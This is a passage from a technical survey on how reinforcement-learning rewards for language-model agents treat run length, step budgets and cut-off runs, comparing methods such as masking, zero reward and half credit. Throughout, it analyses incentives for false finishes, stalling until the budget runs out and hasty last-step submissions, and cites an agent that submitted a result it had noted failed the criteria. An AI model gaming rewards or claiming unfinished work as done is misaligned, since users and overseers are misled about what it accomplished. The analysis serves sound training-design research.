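They set $\alpha$ to 1, which reduces this to $T_{\min}/T_i$. Failed runs earn 0 however short they are. In the shop example, the correct finish would earn 1, and the stalled run would earn 14/30, or 0.47, if the scorer counts it as a success.

The term raised success on 116 phone tasks from 69.1% to 71.1%, a difference of about two tasks. When Xu and colleagues removed the part of their method that replays successful runs, the term produced a larger gain, from 58.5% to 63.6%. At every level of difficulty, the agent trained with the term took fewer steps more often than the agent trained without it. This also held on tasks that both agents solved, so the difference did not come only from solving easier tasks.

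Liu and colleagues divide a bonus among the successful runs on a task. They compare the runs in pairs, and run $i$ scores

$$p_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log T_j - \log T_i}{0.1}\right)$$

against run $j$, where $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A run's bonus is proportional to its average score. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, success was 98.4% with the bonus and 93.0% without it, and runs were generally shorter after the early part of training. A bonus based on absolute length gave 97.7%. The test had 128 episodes, so the gap between the two kinds of bonus is a single episode.

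The ALFWorld result is weaker evidence about stopping than about efficient work, because ALFWorld normally ends an episode as soon as the goal is met. Liu and colleagues also report that their agent averaged 10.06 turns on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, against 18.86 for one trained with plain GRPO. That comparison covers their whole method, including extra training on the agent's mistakes. The method also raised success from 66.4% to 89.6%, and because failed runs often last until the budget runs out, an agent can shorten its average run by failing less often. *TrajEvolve* (2026) therefore reports the length of successful runs separately.

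Efficiency terms can also reduce success. In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026), a bonus for using fewer rounds lowered success late in training by 8 percentage points under each of two reward designs. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that a uniform penalty on every step of written reasoning severely reduced accuracy on hard mathematics problems. Those steps are not actions in an environment, but the penalty has the same weakness as the bonus, because it lowers the reward as much for a necessary step as for a useless one.

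### Rewarding only short successes

Limiting an efficiency term to successful runs removes the direct reward for failing quickly. With a perfect verifier, a false finish earns 0 whether it comes at step 5 or step 25. But the agent has to decide before it knows the result, so the term can still favor stopping without checking. The discount in the table applied only to successes, yet with a factor of 0.97 it made stopping at 0.7 better than checking.

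When a verifier wrongly passes an early false finish, a score that favours shorter runs also rewards it for being quick. Suppose a judge passes the shop's false finish at step 12. Under Xu and colleagues' formula, it earns 1 as the shortest success, while the correct finish at step 14 earns only 12/14, or 0.86. If the five shop runs form one group and the judge also passes the stalled run, the false finish has a leave-one-out advantage of 0.69 and the correct finish 0.51, so training would favour the false finish.

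Xu and colleagues used a reward model with 86% accuracy for some of their training tasks, so such errors were possible. They tested the efficiency term only on tasks with rule-based rewards, partly to keep the reward model's bias out of the comparison. On tasks that both agents failed, the agent trained with the efficiency term also tended to take fewer steps. Some of those failures may have been earlier false finishes, but the paper does not report how they ended.

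GRPO's scaling can also magnify a small bonus for speed. Suppose a group consists of two successful runs, one that took 14 steps and one that took 15 because the agent reread the kettle's page. Liu and colleagues' formula gives them scores of 0.67 and 0.33, and the scaling then makes their advantages differ as much as if one run had succeeded and the other had failed.

*FrogNano* (2026), which trains a coding agent, avoids this by dropping groups in which every run had the same outcome before it applies the length penalty. Length then matters only in groups that also contain failures, where the difference between success and failure usually dominates. The penalty applies to successful runs that the agent finished, and only beyond a free allowance of $N$ tokens:

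$$R(n) = 1 - \alpha \ln(n/N) \quad \text{for } n > N$$

A run within the allowance can include a final check at no cost.

If a trainer knows $t^*$, the allowance can start there. The shop agent might get three steps without penalty after the second cancellation, to reread the order pages and finish, and then be penalized for each further step. This rule would not push the agent to rush the cancellations. An early false finish would gain nothing from it, because an unfinished run has no $t^*$. The rule would fail if the checker recorded completion too early, because the agent would then be penalized for steps it still needed.

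## Scoring runs cut off by the step budget

A length penalty on successful runs doesn't settle how to score a run that never reaches a finish action. Two of the five shop runs end this way, one with both orders cancelled and the other with the kettle order still open. Neither agent claimed to be finished, so the trainer can grade only the final state and must decide whether failing to stop should lower the score.

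Developers have tried several rules:

- Zero reward: the run scores 0, whatever state it left. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, train coding agents this way. Only an explicit submission can earn a reward.
- A fixed penalty: *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, gives −0.5 to any run that fails to reach its stop condition, because its rubric can't reliably judge an incomplete run.
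- A length penalty: a run loses reward for each step beyond a threshold, so a run that uses the whole budget loses the most.
- Masking: the trainer leaves the run out of the update.
- Forced submission: the trainer grades the final state as if the agent had submitted it, with full or reduced credit.

### The same four runs under each rule

Suppose an agent attempts one coding task four times. It submits a correct patch, submits a wrong patch, runs out of steps with a correct patch in place, and runs out of steps with a wrong one. The table gives each run's advantage under the leave-one-out rule, which subtracts the mean reward of the other runs:

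| Rule for cut-off runs | Submitted, correct | Submitted, wrong | Cut off, correct | Cut off, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | 1 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Fixed penalty of 0.5 | 1.33 | 0 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| Forced submission, full credit | 0.67 | −0.67 | 0.67 | −0.67 |
| Forced submission, half credit | 0.83 | −0.5 | 0.17 | −0.5 |
| Masking, runs stay in the baseline at 0 | 1 | −0.33 | no update | no update |
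| Masking, runs leave the baseline | 1 | −1 | no update | no update |

With half credit, for example, the rewards are 1, 0, 0.5 and 0. The correct cut-off run has an advantage of 0.5 − 1/3 = 0.17.

A reward of zero scores the unsubmitted correct patch the same as the two wrong ones, so training discourages even the edit that fixed the bug. Under the fixed penalty, a wrong submission scores better than no submission, so an agent near its limit gains by submitting anything, even a patch it expects to fail. Submitting such a patch is a false finish if the agent also claims success.

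Half credit is a compromise between the two reward columns in the shop table, which gave the completed but unreported run 1 and 0.

Masked cut-off runs can still affect the update through the baseline, the average that the trainer compares the submitted runs against. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which trains research agents, masks every token of a cut-off run but keeps the run's reward in the group statistics. If that reward is 0, the two submitted runs in the example have advantages of 1 and −0.33. The sum is positive, so on balance training makes submitting more likely. If the trainer also drops the cut-off runs from the baseline, the advantages are 1 and −1, and training has no net effect on submitting.

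Dropping cut-off runs from the baseline can teach an agent to stall. Suppose its submissions on some task pass 60% of the time overall, but only 20% of the time when its own tests are still failing. Submitting with failing tests then has an average advantage of about −0.4, while stalling until the step budget runs out has an advantage of 0, so training favours stalling. If half of all runs stall and count as 0 in the baseline, but still get no advantage themselves, the baseline falls to 0.3 and the average advantage of submitting with failing tests rises to −0.1. This weakens the incentive to stall but doesn't remove it.

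### DeepSWE and the case for masking

Agent training adopted masking from training on single long answers. Such training usually penalises answers that exceed the length limit, which adds noise because sound reasoning can lose reward just for being long. *DAPO* (2025), a method for reinforcement learning on problems such as competition mathematics, therefore masks answers that hit the limit, a technique it calls overlong filtering. As an alternative, the paper proposes a softer penalty that grows with length over a set interval.

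Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) extends the filter to coding agents under the name compact filtering. Together AI and the research group Agentica trained the agent with reinforcement learning alone on about 4,500 programming tasks from the R2E-Gym dataset. A patch earned a reward of 1 if it passed a selection of tests and 0 otherwise. According to Agentica's model card, *DeepSWE-Preview*, the trainer masked any run that reached the maximum context length, the maximum number of steps or a 20-minute limit on generation.

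Together AI defends the filter on the grounds that an agent can pass the tests by accident. It may fix a bug in its first ten steps without knowing it, then patch random files until its budget runs out. If the tests still pass, rewarding that final state also reinforces the random patching, and training can collapse as such habits accumulate. Rewarding only deliberate submissions should encourage the agent to test its work until it is confident enough to submit.

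This is a good argument against giving forced submissions full credit, which scores the correct cut-off run at 0.67, the same as the correct submission. It doesn't favour masking over zero reward, since zero reward also gives nothing for an accidental pass. The reason to prefer masking comes from DAPO, which argues that a penalty for running out of budget may punish good work.

In an ablation with a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, compact filtering prevented or delayed the collapse of the training reward. If the unfiltered version rewarded accidental passes, as the argument implies, the ablation compared masking those runs with giving them full credit.

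Together AI also credits the filter with less writing per step and more steps per run. The evidence is a single training run with the filter on, with no comparison run without it. The extra steps could be useful work or could result from the lack of a penalty for reaching the limit. *VL Norm* (2025) found a related effect in a small model solving number puzzles in one answer. Overlong filtering didn't improve performance and produced the longest responses of the methods tested, probably because masking removed the penalty for excess length. DAPO's soft penalty produced the shortest responses but didn't improve performance either, because it limited exploration.

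Developers still use masking. NVIDIA's training documentation for its Nemotron 3 Super model, *SWE-RL (Stages 2.1–2.2)*, lists overlong filtering as switched on in both coding stages. In the stage that trains a full agent, a run can take up to 200 turns and one hour, and tests on the final patch give a reward of 1 or 0. The page doesn't compare masking with other rules or make clear whether the filter covers runs that reach the turn or time limit, or only those that reach the token limit.

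### SWE-Master and the case for half credit

In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that masking made their coding agent worse. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on successful runs by stronger models, then applied reinforcement learning. The agent had up to 150 turns, 90 minutes and 108,000 tokens of context.

Early in reinforcement learning, the limits cut off about 20% of runs. The agent often kept writing tests and changing its code without ever submitting. Song and colleagues tested the patches these runs left behind and found that 24.3% were correct, so about 5% of all runs had solved the task but received no reward. The researchers attribute this to underconfidence, which led the agent to repeat its checks, and to tests too strict for the agent to satisfy.

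The remedy was forced submission at reduced credit. With $r$ equal to 1 if the patch passes the tests and 0 if it fails, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the agent submitted} \\ \alpha\, r & \text{if the run reached a time, turn or token limit} \\ 0 & \text{if the container failed} \end{cases}$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.5. The trainer masks runs that end because a container or server failed.

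After each turn, the agent also reads a message with its current step, the maximum and the number of steps left. At step 120 of 150, for example, it reads that it has 30 steps left.

Song and colleagues compared half credit with DeepSWE's rule, which they describe as zero reward plus masking. The masked run lost reward steadily and then collapsed, while the run with half credit improved steadily. With half credit, the agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming issues, rose from 57.8% to 61.4%, and that of a 4-billion-parameter version rose from 27.6% to 33.4%.

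The paper also states that zero reward without masking lowered the average reward and eventually caused a collapse, but the plot it cites shows the final, stable training run. The paper therefore has direct evidence for preferring half credit to masking, but only a description to support its claim about zero reward.

Half credit doesn't always reinforce a correct cut-off run. In a group of four, the run's advantage depends on how many of the other three earned full credit:

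| Other runs that submitted a correct patch | Half credit | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 of 3 | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| 2 of 3 | −0.17 | −0.67 |
| 3 of 3 | −0.5 | −1 |

On a task that the agent usually solves, half credit penalises the failure to submit. On a task that it rarely solves, the cut-off run may be the only one with a positive advantage, so training somewhat reinforces both finding the fix and all the steps wasted afterwards. Accidental passes would therefore do the most harm on hard tasks. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.2 would reduce that harm but also give less credit for fixes the agent found but failed to submit.

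At the last step, the agent still does better by submitting. If its patch has a chance $p$ of being correct, its expected reward is $p$ for submitting and $0.5p$ for running out of steps. But the rule doesn't penalize wrong submissions, so, like an ordinary 0/1 reward, it doesn't discourage false finishes.

### Working almost to the limit

Training with half credit didn't make the agent finish early. On SWE-bench Verified, the fine-tuned model averaged about 94 turns per task, and the model trained with reinforcement learning averaged 111. The second model's runs most often lasted between 120 and 140 turns, close to the limit of 150.

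Song and colleagues interpret this as more thorough debugging, and the trained agent did run more commands and make more edits. The reward also favours this pattern. A correct submission earns 1 whether it comes at turn 40 or turn 149, so further checks don't lower the reward as long as they don't break the patch. Only the drop to 0.5 at the limit gives the agent a reason to stop, and it can see from the message when that limit is near.

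It is uncertain how much the extra turns helped. Success rates for both models levelled off above a limit of about 125 turns. Longer runs also succeeded less often, although this is at least partly because harder tasks take longer. The paper doesn't report how often the trained model's runs were cut off, which would show more directly whether it had learned to submit.

### Why the two experiments may disagree

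When a cut-off run contains a correct patch, Together AI considers the patch a likely accident, while Song and colleagues consider it good work that the agent lacked the confidence to submit. A trainer could distinguish these cases by testing saved copies of the code from each turn. If the patch became correct at turn 60 and the agent only reran its tests after that, the agent was probably too cautious. If one of many unrelated edits happened to fix the bug at turn 149, the pass was probably luck. Neither source reports when the patches became correct.

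Song and colleagues attribute the conflict to the starting models and the training data. DeepSWE began without fine-tuning on example runs and used tasks that they consider easier. The experiments also differed in other ways:

| | DeepSWE | SWE-Master |
|---|---|---|
| Model in the comparison | Qwen3-14B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
| Training before reinforcement learning | No example runs | Successful runs by stronger models |
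| Tasks | R2E-Gym | Tasks from several datasets that stronger models solved only some of the time |
| Attempts per task | 8 in the final training run | 4 |
| Alternative to masking | No filter | Forced submission at half credit |

Some of Together AI's failed experiments fit Song and colleagues' explanation. Together AI tried reinforcement learning on four models that it had first fine-tuned on runs by Claude models, and none improved after 100 iterations. Training on two other task collections also helped little, because the agent often failed every attempt at a task. But Together AI doesn't say whether these experiments used compact filtering, so masking may not have caused the failures.

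The number of attempts per task could matter too. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes a training run in which many good attempts hit the limit. Masking them discarded most of the batch. Too few attempts remained in each group to differ in reward, so the advantages vanished and learning stopped. No error message showed the cause. Raising the limit so that the good attempts could finish solved the problem.

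Small groups are more vulnerable to this. If each run independently has a 50% chance of being cut off, a group of four has a 31% chance of keeping fewer than two runs, while a group of eight has a 4% chance. At SWE-Master's initial cut-off rate of 20%, the chance for a group of four is about 3%. A shortage of runs therefore probably didn't start the collapse, though it could have contributed if masking allowed the cut-off rate to rise. Cut-offs also tend to cluster on hard tasks, where the agent has the fewest successes to learn from.

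A fair test would train the same starting model on the same tasks under masking, zero reward and half credit, then repeat this with a model that had no fine-tuning. Several training runs for each combination would show how often collapse happens by chance.

### Zero reward can train stably

*Arctic-SWE* gives a reason to doubt that the rule for cut-off runs causes every collapse. Liu, Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model repeatedly on 160 coding tasks that it could already sometimes solve. With a sound training method, the model should eventually master such a small set, so failure points to a fault in the method.

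Their rule ends a run immediately if the agent repeats a tool call, uses an invalid format, or runs out of turns or tokens. The run scores 0, and the trainer includes that 0 when it computes advantages for the group. With this rule alone, the success rate reached 74.5% but began to collapse after 42 passes through the tasks, when format errors appeared in the agent's output. The software that reads tool calls had been repairing malformed ones, so the agent could still earn rewards for them.

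A check on the agent's raw output stopped the collapse, and the success rate held at around 80%. Liu, Wang and colleagues then corrected faults in the training system, such as numerical differences between the software that ran the agent and the software that updated it, and the success rate reached 95.8% late in training. The original rule still collapsed after these corrections without the check on raw output.

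On a larger set of 3,606 tasks, the full method raised the model's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 47.4% to 62.0%, with zero reward for cut-off runs and no length penalty. Zero reward therefore doesn't always cause collapse. The experiments don't establish whether it is better than half credit, because they changed several parts of the method together and didn't compare the two rules.

### Charging for length

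Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, kept cut-off runs in training and penalised long runs. They adapted DAPO's soft penalty to count steps instead of tokens. A run of $|\tau|$ steps earns its test result, 1 or 0, plus

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |\tau| < L_{\text{thr}} \\[4pt] \dfrac{L_{\text{thr}} - |\tau|}{T_{\max} - L_{\text{thr}}} & \text{if } |\tau| \ge L_{\text{thr}} \end{cases}$$

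The threshold $L_{\text{thr}}$ was 10 steps. The step budget $T_{\max}$ was 40 in the first stage of training and 80 in the second. A run that uses the whole budget loses 1. In the first stage, a run of 25 steps loses 0.5.

Golubev and colleagues warn against masking because, in their experiments, the longest runs often came from an agent stuck in a loop. Discarding those runs removes the examples that would teach the agent not to loop, so looping can become more frequent. The training data also no longer represents the agent's actual behaviour. This warning agrees with the calculation above, in which stalling carried no penalty under masking. However, Golubev and colleagues don't report a measured comparison.

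The penalty can also reward quick false finishes. Return to the group of four, with a budget of 40 steps, and suppose that the unsubmitted patches earn nothing. If both submissions come at step 25, the rewards are 0.5, −0.5, −1 and −1. The leave-one-out advantages are then 1.33, 0, −0.67 and −0.67, the same as under the fixed penalty. If both submissions come at step 10, the wrong one has an advantage of +0.33. Training would make that hasty submission more likely because the other wrong run took longer. (Golubev and colleagues compute advantages as GRPO does, which changes the sizes of these numbers but not their signs.)

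A correct patch also scores very little if it is submitted late, and at the last step it scores 0, the same as a wrong patch submitted at step 10. In the first stage, each step beyond the tenth lowers the score by about 0.033, so another step is worth taking only if it raises the chance of passing by more than 3.3 percentage points. In the second stage, which has a larger budget, the threshold is 1.4 points.

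The agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.5% before reinforcement learning to 35.7% after the first stage and 39.0% after the second. In the second stage, runs became longer and more of them ended in a submission. These changes can't be attributed to the penalty alone, because the second stage also doubled the step budget and the maximum context length. Golubev and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding success alone encourages an agent to submit a patch "at any cost", even when it is unlikely to work. They suggest training the agent to estimate its confidence so that it can decide when to abstain.

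### A budget ending as a missing outcome

Statisticians have a related problem with incomplete records. If a medical study ends after five years, the researchers know only that the surviving patients lived at least that long. Statisticians call these outcomes censored. Counting these patients as deaths would be wrong, and leaving them out would bias the results towards people who died early.

*Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) applies this idea to agents that state their confidence at each step. A good score should reward the agent most for reporting its true chance of eventually succeeding. When the step budget ends the run first, nobody knows whether the agent would have succeeded.

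Let $F$ be the agent's stated chance of success at some step, and $q$ the actual chance that it would have succeeded if the run had continued from the point where the budget ended it. Under a logarithmic score, a cut-off run contributes

$$q\log F + (1-q)\log(1-F)$$

for that step. An evaluator can estimate $q$ by continuing the run many times from the same point. This is expensive, so Raghu and colleagues also use a pessimistic approximation that sets $q$ to 0 and counts every cut-off run as a failure. The approximation changes what the agent should report. If a run has a 30% chance of success after the cut, the exact score is highest at a stated confidence of 0.3, but the approximation is highest at 0. It rewards an accurate forecast of success within the budget, not of eventual success.

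The exact method depends on two assumptions. For a given task, the limit must be independent of when the outcome would have become clear. The cut must also give the evaluator no information about the outcome beyond what everything before it already provides. A step budget fixed in advance can satisfy both assumptions. A monitor that stops a run because the agent seems likely to fail violates them, as would the loop detectors and checkers that end a run when progress stops.

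Raghu and colleagues tested the approximation on 500 runs of WebShop, a simulated shopping site. They excluded 192 runs that ended because the agent produced malformed output, since such errors probably depend on how well the agent was doing. Of the remaining 308 runs, 145 had reached the step limit. The runs that reached the limit averaged 30 steps, compared with about 10 for the completed runs, and were probably harder. The agent's stated confidence was almost the same in both groups, so it did little to predict which runs would reach the limit.

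Evaluating only the completed runs would have left out nearly half of the sample, including many of the hardest tasks. Adding the cut-off runs as failures raised the average score from −0.816 to −0.657. Because this approximation assumed the outcomes of the added runs, the higher score doesn't show that the agent's forecasts were better than they had seemed.

The training rules resemble these choices. Zero reward sets $q$ to 0, and masking drops the run. Bootstrapping from a critic's estimate can approximate $q$. Forced submission measures whether the task is complete at the cut, which can be very different from $q$. If the shop agent has opened the kettle's cancellation form at step 30 and needs one more click, forced submission gives it 0 although $q$ may be 0.9. If it has instead been clicking a dead button for 20 steps, both the score and $q$ are close to 0.

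The comparison is imperfect because Raghu and colleagues evaluate an agent that doesn't change, whereas an agent in training can learn to reach the step limit more often if doing so protects it from a bad score. Fixing the budget in advance doesn't prevent this. The comparison also doesn't hold when the limit is part of the task, as with a visible deadline, because then no outcome is missing.

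## How the size and visibility of the step budget shape stopping

A visible deadline changes both what an agent should do and how a trainer should score it. If the shop agent knows that three of its 30 steps remain, it should confirm the kettle's cancellation and report instead of checking the lamp again. Without a counter, it has no reason to act differently at step 27 than at step 10. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) derives separate training rules for limits that are part of the task and limits that only make training convenient.

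### Two targets for the last step

Both rules apply to methods that use a critic. After each step, the trainer adjusts the critic's estimate $\hat{v}$ for the state the agent has just left, moving it towards a target $y$. The target combines the reward $r$ for the step with the estimate for the new state $s'$. When the limit is part of the task, the agent has to see the time left, and the estimate also depends on the number of remaining steps $n$:

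$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the run ended, for any reason} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat{v}(s', n) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When the limit is only a convenience, the run could have continued, so the trainer adds the estimate for the last state as well:

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself ended the run} \\ r + \gamma\,\hat{v}(s') & \text{otherwise, including at the limit} \end{cases}$$

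Suppose the shop agent uses step 30 to open the kettle's cancellation form. The step earns no reward, $\gamma$ is 1, and an agent with the form open and steps to spare succeeds 90% of the time. The first rule sets the target to 0, because no step remains for confirming the form, while the second sets it to 0.9.

If the trainer treats a timeout as the end of the task but the agent can't see how many steps remain, opening the form has a target of 0 at the limit and 0.9 at any earlier step. If a quarter of the attempts to open it come at the limit, the estimate settles near 0.675, which is too low early in a run and too high at the end. That proportion also changes as the agent learns, and Pardo and colleagues point out that this makes training less stable.

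A small game shows why an agent needs to know how many steps remain. At each step, it can wait for no reward or jump into a trap. Jumping earns one point, but the agent then loses a point at every later step. In a ten-step run, an agent that knows how many steps remain waits for nine steps, jumps on the tenth and scores 1. An agent that doesn't know does best by never jumping, and scores 0.

Training with the wrong rule can teach an agent to end its runs badly. With a visible limit of 300 steps, a simulated one-legged robot learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, which gained distance but would have made it fall if the run had continued. With the second rule and training runs of only 200 steps, the robot learned to hop for at least a million steps. The equivalent for a language-model agent is a hasty submission on the last step. That makes sense if the user set the deadline,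 but it is a bad habit if an engineer set the limit to save computing costs.

The second rule works only if the critic is reliable. When the shop agent clicks a dead button, the page stays the same, so with $\gamma = 1$ the target for that page is the critic's own current estimate. If the critic wrongly estimates the chance of success at 0.5, more clicks won't correct the error, and the agent may learn that stalling is worth 0.5. To bring the estimate down, the trainer needs some runs that reach a real ending, or a $\gamma$ below 1.

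The leave-one-out rule and GRPO have no critic, so they have no estimate to add at the limit. They use the reward from the complete record, which ends at the limit. A trainer who uses them can still apply the first remedy by showing the remaining steps, as SWE-Master does after each turn. The second remedy would require training a critic or continuing a sample of cut-off runs to see how they end. Without either remedy, training maximises reward within the limit, even if the developer never meant the limit to be part of the task.

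### What short and long training budgets teach

Agents often stop with most of their budget unused. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) gave a web agent built on Gemma 3 12B up to 30 steps for tasks that mostly need about six. When the agent tried to finish, the software prompted it to think again. The agent changed its action about a quarter of the time, and its success rate on 62 WebArena tasks rose from 23.8% to at least 28%. Repeated prompts could also lead it to replace correct answers with wrong ones.

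Shen and colleagues then trained agents under budgets of 5, 10 and 20 steps. In each round, the agent attempted a set of tasks, and the trainer taught it to imitate its successful runs. Failed runs had no effect on training, whether they ended in a false finish or at the step limit. The agent could therefore learn only from successes that fit within the budget.

With a budget of 5 steps, every run that the agent imitated was short. The agent learned quickly but then got worse, and in tests it often stopped too early even though it had many more steps. With a budget of 20 steps, some of the successful runs had wandered first. The agent learned more slowly and at first imitated habits such as going back and clicking random links.

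Their method, TTI, starts with a short budget and lengthens it. In training round $i$, the budget is

$$h_i = \min(h_{\min}\cdot i,\; h_{\max})$$

The budget was 10 steps in the first round, 20 in the second and 30 from the third onwards. A slower schedule added one step per round. After ten rounds, the success rate was 32.3% with the faster schedule and 29.5% with the slower one, a difference of about two tasks out of 62.

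The larger experiments used thousands of synthetic training tasks and two full benchmarks. The last column describes how run length changed during training on a held-out set of 78 WebVoyager tasks:

| Training budget | Success on WebVoyager (427 tasks) | Success on WebArena (812 tasks) | Run length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.8% | 18.3% | |
| 10 steps throughout | 59.1% | 23.8% | Fell steadily |
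| 30 steps throughout | 45.2% | 19.0% | Rose sharply |
| Growing from 10 to 30 steps | 64.8% | 26.1% | Fell, then rose as the budget grew |

On WebVoyager, training with a 30-step limit throughout left the agent worse than no training. The training method may be part of the reason. It imitates a successful run that wandered for 20 steps as readily as a direct one, and never penalises a run for reaching the limit. A method that also learns from failures might reduce this wandering, and Shen and colleagues suggest trying GRPO or PPO next.

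The growing budget did not help on every website. Switching to it from the fixed 10-step budget raised the success rate from 25.7% to 57.1% on a recipe site but lowered it from 74.1% to 48.3% on Amazon. On some of the weaker-performing sites, the agent left to search the wider web instead of using the site's own filters. Each site had only about 33 tasks, so these figures are less reliable than the averages.

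Better use of the budget also didn't guarantee an honest finish. One trained agent had to find a code repository created in 2022. It found one from 2021, wrote that this didn't meet the criteria and submitted it anyway. Training may have reinforced some false finishes, because the judgments of the model that selected successful runs matched WebArena's own checks only 88.9% of the time.

Golubev and colleagues' coding agent and the agents trained on Parallel WebBench may also have learned the length of their training runs, but neither experiment changed only the step budget.

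### Showing the agent its remaining budget

A developer can also give an agent a counter without training it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, studied agents that answer hard questions by searching the web and reading pages. Each of the two tools had its own limit, and a run ended when the agent answered or used up either limit. The table gives averages for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions that need persistent searching:

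| Limit per tool | Counter shown | Correct answers | Searches | Pages read | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 cents |
| 30 | No | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0 cents |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8 cents |

Raising the limit from 30 to 100 barely changed what the agent did. It stopped after about 14 searches because it judged that its answer was good enough or that it was stuck.

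The counter, called Budget Tracker, gives the agent a short guide to using tools at different budget levels. After every tool result, it shows how many calls the agent has used and how many remain. With a limit of 100, the counter raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points in all nine combinations of three models and three question sets, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Without the counter, accuracy was 2.1 points higher with a limit of 100 than with a limit of 30, although the agent made only about half a search more. Chance variation in one comparison may therefore be as large as the counter's effect.

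Liu and colleagues built BATS, a more complete system that uses the same counter. When the agent proposes an answer, a separate check labels each condition in the question as satisfied, contradicted or unverifiable. Depending on the result and the remaining budget, the system accepts the answer, continues the search or tries another approach. It keeps making new attempts until a budget runs out, and a model then picks the best answer.

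BATS raised accuracy on BrowseComp from 12.6% to 24.6%. When the system stopped at the first answer that passed its check, accuracy was 18.7%. About half of the gain therefore came from continuing after an answer had passed, which suggests that the check accepted many wrong answers. Spending the whole budget can compensate for a weak stopping decision without improving it.

### Stopping on evidence or on the clock

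A step counter might help an agent judge when more work is worthwhile, or it might only give the agent a point at which to answer. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to distinguish these possibilities in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*. Agents answered questions using a small knowledge base, with at most eight actions including the final answer. The researchers could make the knowledge base fail by replacing any search result with an irrelevant paragraph. Depending on the condition, it worked throughout, failed throughout, recovered after one to three bad results, or failed from the third result on.

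After each result, they asked the agent whether it was useful, using a separate copy of the conversation so that the answer never entered the actual run. Every model they questioned called at least 97% of a failing source's results useless. Most also recognised a relevant paragraph when it first appeared, although Qwen2.5-7B did so only 57% of the time.

These judgments rarely led the agents to stop. After five results in a row it had judged useless, Qwen3-8B answered on only 1 of 292 questions. Llama-3.1-8B answered on 1 of 282, and the larger Qwen3-32B on 19 of 284. The agents' beliefs about the value of further searching don't fully explain this, since Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering at once.

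At first, Zhang and colleagues did not tell the agents about the budget or that a missing answer counted as wrong, so the agents had some reason to continue. The researchers then stated both in the prompt, showed a counter and allowed answers from memory. The three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters now answered, but 51% to 79% of their answers on a failing source came on the last possible action. When the budget doubled to 16 actions, they typically answered on the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. They made about twice as many tool calls but got no more answers right.

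In another condition, the software enforced a stopping rule by removing every option except answering after five useless judgments in a row. On a failing source, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B then typically answered at the sixth action under either budget. Success rose for all four open models in the main experiment, including Qwen3-32B, and for Claude Haiku 4.5.

The best number of useless results to allow before forcing an answer depends on how sources fail. When a source recovered only after five useless results, the rule forced an answer just before the source started working, and Qwen3-8B's success rate fell by 21 percentage points.

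This experiment measured when agents leave a failing source, not whether they stop honestly. A wrong answer and no answer both scored 0, and admitting that the evidence was missing earned no separate reward. When the rule forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer, it was right on 114 of 284 questions. Without the rule, it ran out of actions on 282 of them. The forced answers raised its score, but 170 of them were wrong, and any of those it presented as fact were false finishes. An agent that recognised the failing source and said so would have been more useful to someone who needed a reliable answer.

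### Why success rates can't reveal the stopping rule

Suppose three agents use a source that fails every time. The first always answers at action 6, the second answers on its last action, and the third answers after five useless results in a row. If each knows the answers to 20% of the questions from memory, all three score 20%.

Doubling the budget identifies the agent that waits for the deadline, because its answer moves from action 8 to action 16. The other two still answer at action 6. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to compare runs that reach the same step with different evidence. For example, one run might return five useless results, and another a useless result, a useful one and then three useless ones. The agent that stops at a fixed step would answer at action 6 in both runs, while the agent that waits for five useless results in a row would do so only in the first.

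Zhang and colleagues measure this difference across many runs. Let $t$ be the number of results so far and $s$ the number of useless judgments in a row, up to the latest result. Their measure is

$$\Delta = \sum_{t=3}^{6} w_t \Bigl[P(\text{answer} \mid t,\ s=t) - P(\text{answer} \mid t,\ 1 \le s \le t-2)\Bigr]$$

The first probability covers runs in which every result looked useless, and the second covers runs in which the latest result looked useless but an earlier one looked useful. The weights $w_t$ give more influence to steps with many runs of both kinds. $\Delta$ should be zero for an agent that decides when to stop only from the clock or the deadline, and positive for one that becomes more likely to stop as useless results accumulate.

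The table compares success, averaged over all the source conditions, with $\Delta$. "Budget stated" refers to the prompt with the counter, the warning and permission to answer from memory:

| Model | Success: basic prompt | Success: budget stated | Success: enforced rule | $\Delta$: basic prompt | $\Delta$: budget stated | $\Delta$: enforced rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 32.8% | 23.7% | −0.11 | −0.18 | +0.33 |
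| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3% | 31.2% | 32.8% | −0.02 | −0.10 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.8% | 46.4% | 47.4% | −0.06 | −0.20 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% | 58.1% | 57.2% | −0.07 | 0.00 | +0.33 |

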